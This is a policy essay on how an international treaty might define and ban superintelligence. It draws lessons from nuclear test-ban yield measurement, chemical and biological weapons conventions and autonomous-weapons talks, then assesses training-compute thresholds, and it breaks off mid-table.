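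States may also leave a treaty without proving anything. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and Abbott and colleagues point out that each state judges this for itself. If an AI treaty had such a clause and nobody could check whether states were complying with its definition, suspicion alone might end it. A precise definition is therefore useful partly because it lets states that comply reassure one another.

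### Rules, standards and who applies them

Abbott and colleagues treat precision as a matter of degree, with more precise texts leaving less room for reasonable disagreement. They contrast rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", with standards, such as "do not drive recklessly". Under a rule, lawmakers decide beforehand which conduct is unacceptable, while under a standard a court decides afterwards, once it knows the facts.

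A limit on training compute is a rule, while "materially advance toward ASI" is a standard. A developer can tell whether it would comply with the rule before it buys any chips, but the rule will not cover dangerous methods that its drafters did not foresee. The standard can cover those methods, but how it applies is uncertain until somebody decides, and with AI that decision might come after the dangerous system is running.

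A precise rule isn't always stricter than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. That instruction would slow them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 wouldn't slow them at all. Likewise, a cautious government might restrain its laboratories more under a general duty not to approach superintelligence than under a generous FLOP limit.

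Standards work well inside countries because courts and regulators gradually make them more exact. The original European competition rules banned price-fixing agreements and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, because the drafters could not anticipate every kind of misconduct. European courts and regulators then developed the general ban into a detailed body of law. Few international agreements have institutions like these, so states usually interpret for themselves the vague promises that are supposed to restrain them.

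Vague wording can therefore be tolerable if an independent body has the authority to apply it. But the United States has often resisted granting such authority. When states negotiated the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States wanted "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" to limit the court's discretion. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. If the United States will not accept a strong interpreter, the treaty's text has to be more exact, which is difficult while methods of measuring AI are immature.

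Governments may still choose vague wording on purpose. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer softer commitments, with less precision or weaker enforcement, because these have advantages. A state that is unsure about AI might sign a general promise years before it would accept a numerical threshold.

### What changes when people can go to prison?

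A restriction treaty would probably leave each state to pass the laws that bind its own laboratories. National courts can interpret standards, but in a criminal case they also have to ask whether the accused had fair warning.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes under national or international law when they committed them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interprets this principle of legality as requiring criminal laws to be clear and precise. States may not suspend Article 15 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

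The principle conflicts with evolving interpretation. A tribunal might decide in 2032 that "frontier model" has come to include small models distilled from large ones. States would then have to apply the treaty that way, but a prosecutor could not safely use the new meaning against an engineer who trained such a model in 2030.

American courts reach a similar result through the constitutional guarantee of due process. They strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is loose enough to invite arbitrary enforcement. A criminal law can still use a general standard. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal liability under the Sherman Act, a broadly worded antitrust law, and observed that people's fates often depend on judging a matter of degree correctly.

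In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the same court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause required judges to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. But the court saw no general problem with applying words like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

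The American superintelligence bill, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, has weaknesses on both counts. A prosecution that relied on what a model's traits "could lead to" would require the kind of speculation the court rejected in *Johnson*. A prosecution based on a particular model breaking into a particular network would be safer from that objection. The main ban's phrase "most domains or tasks" is ambiguous, but a court might save it by reading it narrowly.

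Sanders and Casar compare the maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because people who build a nuclear weapon know what they are building, whereas AI researchers may not know whether a model will outperform people until they have trained and tested it. Even a perfectly precise capability threshold could still give them no warning. The bill partly addresses this by covering reckless violations, since a developer can knowingly take a serious risk of crossing the threshold, but that does not help a developer who cannot tell where the threshold is.

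Advance rulings would help more, because the Supreme Court has been more tolerant of unclear business regulation when a company can ask the regulator what it means. Roll Call reports that the bill would make the new AI department write rules requiring firms to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. If the department also ruled on whether a planned system fell under the permanent ban, a developer could find out before risking prison.

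A national court may also read a treaty's definition more narrowly than its drafters wrote it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of a rival, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover her conduct, despite its broad definition of a chemical weapon. If courts in different countries narrowed an AI ban in different ways, the same model could be illegal in one country and legal in another.

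### Requirements for an AI definition

A treaty could fall short of every item below and still be valid. The items concern whether anyone could use and enforce it:

1. The definition covers some AI work and leaves some out, and a reader can tell from the text and purpose roughly where the boundary lies.
2. Competent inspectors who have the same evidence reach the same verdict, whichever state the developer comes from.
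3. The line tracks the danger closely enough that other states would regard crossing it as a serious breach.
4. The text says which terms keep their original meaning, which may change, and who decides.
5. Someone other than the accused state can apply the definition, or the wording is exact enough that self-serving readings are easy to recognize.
6. Other states can obtain and check the evidence in time to act before the harm.
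7. Wherever prison is a possible penalty, developers can find out before they act whether the act is a crime.

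## How have earlier treaties banned things they could not measure well?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. For fourteen years both countries said they were observing the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty and American officials thought they could not measure yields well enough to enforce it. The treaty is the most useful precedent for a numerical limit on AI because its drafters set an exact number while the instruments for checking it were still poor.

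### A blank space on treaty paper

The negotiators finished the text of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks and had it printed with a blank for the yield limit. Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet diplomats, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that his country's nuclear and defence ministries had wanted a sliding scale, allowing one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The delegation saw that this would need very strict monitoring, which Moscow would not accept, and left the question to the two leaders.

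Accounts differ on how the leaders filled the gap. Timerbaev heard from a former deputy of Henry Kissinger that the American military asked for 600 kilotons and that Kissinger got this down to 200 and then 150. The Soviet foreign minister held out for 200 until his own premier told him to sit down and listen. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that the number rose instead. The American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the defense secretary would go no lower.

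Nobody in either version derives the number from a theory of where the danger begins. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen mainly because it barely affected the American weapons programme. The limit also didn't take effect until 1976, and the United States used the delay to test warheads at two to seven times the threshold.

So a threshold can be arbitrary and still work as law, which gives some support to proposals for a 10²⁴ FLOP limit. But the negotiators in 1974 knew what a 150-kiloton explosion does and that a 160-kiloton explosion does much the same. Nobody can say what two AI models on either side of a compute threshold would do, or whether they would do much the same.

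### How seismologists read a yield

An underground explosion shakes the earth, and instruments thousands of kilometres away record the waves. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, explains the method in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Seismologists take the P wave, a compression wave that usually arrives first. They measure its largest swing in the first few seconds (*A*, in nanometres) and the length of one cycle (*T*, in seconds), and calculate a magnitude:

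*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + a correction for distance

After averaging many stations, they work back from the magnitude to the yield *Y* with a second formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + a correction for the test site

The constants *a* and *b* came from explosions whose yields the Americans knew, namely their own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. Using Nevada as the standard for Soviet tests in Kazakhstan made those tests look too large. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the wave, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site transmits it. American experts had known about the problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

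Because the formula is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large one in yield. The gap between the two sites was about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. The United States kept its value of *b* secret, but if it was 0.75, an uncorrected gap of 0.35 would multiply the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. Two analysts whose site corrections differed by only 0.1, but who agreed on everything else, could then estimate the same test at 150 and 204 kilotons.

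Even with the right correction, seismic estimates vary around the true yield. In the 1980s officials usually described the error as a "factor of two", meaning that if the instruments measured 150 kilotons, the true yield would be between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time, and between 118 and 191 half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that combining several kinds of seismic wave would already reduce the factor to about 1.5.

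### How the error became an accusation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some critics had already been writing of Soviet violations as established fact for years, as in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best seismic estimates above 150 kilotons, if analysts used a low value for the site correction. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the charges of Soviet violations on a failure to account properly for the geology.

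Measurement error alone will sometimes make a state that obeys the rule appear to violate it. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the readings will be too high. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, with a factor-of-two error, twenty such tests would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. Testing many AI models near a capability threshold would create the same problem, so those enforcing an AI treaty would need to judge the pattern of results as well as the worst one.

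The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site became noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, as though the Soviets had first obeyed the limit and then begun to break it. But the Soviets may just have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic.

The Office of Technology Assessment called it misleading for the Defense Department to tell senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The testimony suggested that a country could use this uncertainty to cheat. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the chance of three in a row doing so was about one in 64,000. A country trying to cheat could not control the random error, which might just as easily have made a 300-kiloton test measure 450.

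Systematic error is different because it pushes every reading the same way. If the Americans had overcorrected for Kazakh geology, and the Soviets had known it, the Soviets could have tested somewhat above the limit every time. This is a bigger problem for AI, because much of the error in AI tests is systematic. A developer that knows which abilities a test misses can rely on it to miss them again.

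The standard of proof also became stricter. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two, equivalent to about 2.5 at the higher confidence level used in the 1980s. Once a new method promised a factor of 1.3, that became the acceptable level. An opponent of a treaty can always ask for a more accurate method. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute was about whether to limit testing at all. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a full test ban, which may have influenced this conclusion, but Congress's technical advisers had already made much the same criticism of the statistics.

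### Slight, unintended breaches

The treaty's negotiators allowed for accidental breaches because weapon designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be. A state might aim for 145 kilotons and get 155. The Soviet side raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, and the two governments settled the wording over the next two years. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that they agreed not to count one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. People in the field called this the "whoops" clause. The Americans added that they would check whether such breaches formed a pattern.

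The understanding covered mistakes in making the bomb, not mistakes in measuring its yield, but in practice other states could rarely tell the two apart. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the situation to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A reading of 160 kilotons is like a reading of 58.7 miles per hour, for which no police officer writes a ticket. Other states would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely.

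AI developers also can't predict exactly what a training run will produce, so a similar "whoops" clause for AI seems reasonable. It would have to address what happens to an oversized model, because the model remains after training and can be copied, whereas the surplus energy of an oversized nuclear test is gone in an instant.

### What ended the deadlock

The original protocol addressed the geological problem by requiring each side to give the other data on its test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that both could calibrate their instruments. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the Senate withheld partly because the measurements were too uncertain. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

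By then the Americans were promoting a rival method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower a cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable and shortens the electrical circuit. Engineers calculate the wave's speed from how quickly the circuit shortens, then use that speed and the properties of the rock to estimate the yield, to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But the method requires foreign technicians to be present at every test.

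According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, and the two governments decided to settle the argument by experiment. Each would let the other measure an explosion at its test site. They carried out the first experiment in Nevada in August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The White House announced that day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used existing calibration curves to estimate the Kazakh explosion's yield at 113 kilotons from distant seismic waves alone. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected that seismology, once calibrated, would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

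New protocols in June 1990 gave each side the right to inspect any weapon test above 35 kilotons and to measure the shock wave of any above 50. These low trigger levels made cheating harder, because a country hiding a 300-kiloton test would have to make it look like 35 kilotons instead of 150. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) estimated that digging a cavity large enough to muffle such an explosion would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the Americans might still notice. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

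The old accusation that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty was never fully resolved. A better understanding of the geology had lowered American estimates of the size of past Soviet tests, and the committee could rule out major violations, but it could not distinguish full compliance from a few slight violations. The senators went ahead anyway because slight violations would have benefited anyone very little. The new instruments therefore only had to be accurate enough to rule out violations that mattered.

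That is somewhat encouraging for AI, because it shows that states can live for years with an imperfect measurement if they know roughly how imperfect it is. Yet these seismologists had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Yield is a physical quantity with one true value, and the state that owns the bomb can measure it to within about ten per cent from the radioactive debris. AI evaluators have no comparable way to check a capability score. Stations all over the world detect any explosion as large as 150 kilotons, but a dangerous model gives off no such signal. Calibrating the instruments also took fourteen years, which was possible because the rock under Kazakhstan did not change in that time, whereas a leading AI model is out of date within months.

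### Banning a purpose

The 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit covered only weapon tests, but the Soviet Union also set off 124 nuclear explosions for engineering jobs such as stimulating oil fields and making storage caverns. The explosives used for engineering are essentially the same as weapons, so a state could have disguised weapon tests as engineering projects. The companion treaty of 1976 therefore applied the same limit to peaceful explosions, with observers at the biggest ones. Under an agreed statement quoted by the Aerospace Corporation, developmental testing of nuclear explosives is not a "peaceful application". The 1976 treaty took a year and a half to negotiate, compared with three weeks for the 1974 treaty.

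The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 relies much more heavily on purpose. It counts any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, chlorine is legal when a waterworks uses it to treat water but is a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a barrel bomb.

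The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. The schedules do not define what counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is on none of them. Novichok nerve agents were not listed either when Russian operatives used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack still broke the convention because its broad definition covered them. States added Novichoks to the first schedule the following year.

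This works because quantity is evidence of purpose. A textile company can explain a few drums of a dye chemical that is also an ingredient of mustard gas, but hundreds of tonnes of it at a military depot would be harder to explain. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. They had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons.

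The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test. States may not keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The treaty has no list of banned agents and no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that took charge of the treaty's ratifications, but it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

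A sharper definition would not have helped the Biological Weapons Convention, because nobody would have argued that anthrax by the tonne was a medical supply. Other states lacked access to suspected sites, and they still do, because negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Likewise, a definition of superintelligence would matter only if someone could inspect for compliance, so governments might not want to put all their effort into the definition.

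A ban on AI based on its purpose would avoid the need to measure ability, and the words "seek to develop" superintelligence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty already create a ban of this kind. But an inspector can infer very little about purpose from the number of chips in use, since the same data centre could be training a drug-discovery model or something much worse. The larger problem is that purpose bans are designed for people who mean harm. A chemist making fertilizer does not produce a stockpile of sarin by accident, but the people who fear superintelligence mostly fear that well-meaning companies will build it while trying to cure cancer, and a ban on bad intentions would not cover those companies.

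### Words left open

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but its negotiators deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined. Weapons laboratories do experiments in which a little plutonium may release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. Early in the talks, the nuclear powers wanted to permit different amounts, from about two kilograms of TNT equivalent to a few hundred tonnes. They began to converge on zero in 1995, and a definition would have reopened the argument about what zero means.

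Seismic monitoring can't verify a ban on all nuclear tests, because some explosions are too small to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment had already said that any total ban would have this problem, but could still be worthwhile if its benefits mattered more than the tests that went undetected. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and this later led to a dispute over compliance. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it, and outsiders could not check. The treaty is still not in force, but that is because several states have not ratified it.

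Leaving the term undefined did limited damage here because physicists in every nuclear state share an idea of what a self-sustaining chain reaction is. There is no such shared idea of superintelligence. If a treaty left that word undefined, states would disagree about central cases as well as borderline ones.

The drafters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 tried to cover technology that did not exist yet. The treaty limited systems for shooting down strategic missiles, and described these systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. It also banned developing or testing any such system based in space. The two sides knew that lasers might one day do the same job, so they attached a statement that they would discuss specific limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared.

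In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to test lasers in space for missile defence. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's attached statement on future technologies would have been pointless if the main text already covered lasers, so states could develop and test them freely and needed a further agreement only to deploy them. Senator Sam Nunn and most of the original American negotiators thought the word "currently" in the treaty's list of components made the list only an illustration, and that the treaty covered anything that did the same job. On their reading, the statement was meant to ensure that nobody deployed lasers even at the few land sites where interceptors were legal. Congress used its control of the budget to hold the programme to this stricter reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it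 in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

So a sentence that the drafters added to close a loophole became the main argument that the loophole existed. An AI treaty would face the same risk if it defined prohibited training by today's methods and then promised to "discuss" new ones. The problem would also arise much sooner, since space lasers were still experimental thirteen years after the treaty, whereas AI developers found a new source of progress in run-time computing within a couple of years. A new AI method would also be harder to recognize than an anti-missile laser because it has no single, obvious purpose.

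### Were the nuclear numbers ever definitions?

Three of the best-known numbers in nuclear arms control do not define anything a treaty prohibits: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of enriched uranium, and a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They therefore do not support the idea that nuclear arms control worked because it had precise numbers, or that AI needs an equivalent.

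| Number | Where it stands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" | Inspection goal |
| 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The same | Inspection goal |
| 500 kg over 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Informal export guideline |
| 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Treaty limit |
| 500 to 5,500 km | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Treaty definition |

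The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to make "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" and defines neither. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection agreements aim to detect promptly the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the agency defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It set this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The treaty's ban does not depend on these amounts. A state covered by the ban would break it by building a weapon with 5 kilograms of plutonium, while Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes. The plutonium figure may well be too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms and the US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 could be enough.

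The missile figures come from a non-binding understanding among exporting governments. The first members took 500 kilograms as the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres as a useful distance in a small theatre of war. They agreed that they would normally refuse to export anything above both numbers, but each government makes its own decisions. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some slow drones that exceed both limits as if they did not.

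Some nuclear treaties set binding numerical limits, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles even specified how to work out a missile's range. That treaty still ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres and Russia replied that the missile could reach only 480.

The nuclear precedent therefore suggests that states can prohibit a thing in words and have inspectors use a number they know is approximate. An AI treaty could use training compute as that number. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly with bomb design, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, so the compute figure would need constant review.

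### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The most recent case, lethal autonomous weapons, also involves AI. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. States began discussing them under a UN convention on conventional weapons after a decision in 2013, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules and to finish within two years. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the question open (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). States have still not settled which weapons the law should ban and which it should only regulate, though the conference's president expects the next phase to do so, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026).

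Disagreement over definitions contributed to the delay. For years British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that could understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon could. A 2018 Chinese paper counted a weapon as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, and hardly any general would want such a weapon. The Red Cross preferred a broader definition that includes some air-defence systems navies have used for decades. A government could therefore support a ban under one definition and oppose it under another, even if its view of each weapon stayed the same.

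Still, the lack of agreed definitions looks more like a symptom of the delay than its cause. Every decision in this forum needs consensus, and the countries that have the technology are reluctant to bind themselves, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes. They have now agreed to draft rules before agreeing on exactly what the rules will prohibit, and they could have done the same in 2014.

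The same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, under the same consensus rule and before any army had used them widely. The text covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which defines them by purpose, without a numerical threshold. But no major power was counting on blinding lasers to win its next war, whereas several are counting on autonomous weapons. Advanced AI is closer to autonomous weapons in this respect, because the governments with the most influence over a definition of superintelligence are the ones whose companies are trying to build it.

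## Can a limit on training compute mark the line?

A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before there is a model to test. This makes training compute attractive as a legal limit, and some AI laws and several draft bans already use it. But it measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

### Counting the operations

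A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips multiply by every parameter (roughly, another name for a weight) and add up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. In training they then work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total compute *C* is therefore about

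*C* = 6*ND*

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An inspector can check a developer's declared training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the running time. If a data centre did far more computation than the declared run needed, the developer would have to explain the excess.

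The formula needs care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the developer's figure quoted in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article II* of the draft treaty avoids this ambiguity by counting the operations the chips perform.

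Because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, the same article of the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't halve its declared total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Deciding which operations belong to a model is harder. The European Union's rule adds up all the training that went into the model, while the draft by Scher and colleagues limits each run. Neither approach covers most of a laboratory's computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

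### Where the proposals put the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a specific amount of compute. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes 10²⁵, which it describes as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as a first ceiling. Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, propose the highest limit, 10²⁷.

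| Training FLOP | Who uses it | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | Licence |
| 10²⁵ | American bill S. 5493 | Temporary pause |
| 10²⁵ | European Union | Extra duties |
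| 10²⁶ | California | Duties |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | Ban |

The compute limits in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Part of the gap comes from differences in strategy, since Aguirre and Miotti would let developers train large models under licence, while Scher and colleagues want to stop progress roughly where it is. But the proposals would be closer together if anyone knew how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model.

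The two compute thresholds already in law impose duties on developers rather than ban models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 rolled back nothing already in force, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and a September survey of compute rules, *Beyond Training* (2026), still lists 10²⁵. On 2 August the European Commission also gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and its threshold was still 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026.

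The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations already looks outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Under the Act, a company whose harmless model crosses the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, but a ban at the same figure would stop it from training the model at all. A number that works tolerably in the AI Act might therefore be a poor one for a treaty.

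### Inside the strictest draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has proposed the most detailed compute rules. Its draft does not restrict training below 10²² FLOP because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate before it starts. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.

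The draft sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the compute used to train the best models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both over the limit. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median notable model took 6.3 × 10²² FLOP to train in 2023 and 4.1 × 10²⁴ in 2025, so the typical notable model went from well below the limit to above it in two years.

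The draft sets a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Since nobody can recall those copies, the draft lets people keep using the models but forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. This allowance is generous, because by the formula it covers about 450 billion tokens for a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, while distillation can work with as few as 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the model has to generate many long attempts at each problem. The limit would stop a laboratory from rebuilding an old model on a large scale, but it would not stop improvements that need little compute.

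The last number is the exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. At full speed, 16 of these chips do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Training runs rarely get much more than half of a chip's peak speed, but the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a realistic 8-bit run would take about as long. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, 16 chips is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

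### Large and harmless, small and capable

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A few months later, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with less than a tenth as much compute, and V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have prohibited Llama 3.1-405B but allowed DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-5 is also more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, despite taking less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Compute predicts ability well when developers use similar methods and data, but when methods differ, the model trained with more compute can be the less capable one.

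The lower limits would produce false positives. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has been public since 2023 without causing a catastrophe, yet two of the four proposed bans would make a new run of that size illegal. A large run on poor data, or one that trains a specialist driving model, could also exceed a limit without coming close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. That would help, but someone would have to judge what each exempted model can do, which the FLOP limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

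Better training methods can cause false negatives by letting a more capable model stay under the compute limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can reduce the compute needed even further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent as much training compute, not counting the compute used for BERT itself.

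Later stages of development also weaken the link between training compute and ability. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models matched older models trained with roughly ten times as much compute. Compute used at run time adds further ability, but *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold rule imposes any duty for it.

A treaty can't easily extend a training limit to cover running a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but can run a copy on a cluster of only a few. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, therefore argues that governments have to stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters, and no developer could prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy.

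### How fast does a fixed line age?

Suppose that developers need *k* times less compute each year to reach the same ability. A treaty sets a limit of *L* FLOP and never changes it. After *t* years, the largest legal run produces a model that would originally have taken

*L* × *k*ᵗ

FLOP. Researchers call this the run's effective compute. For a limit of 10²⁴, it grows as follows:

| Years after signing | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
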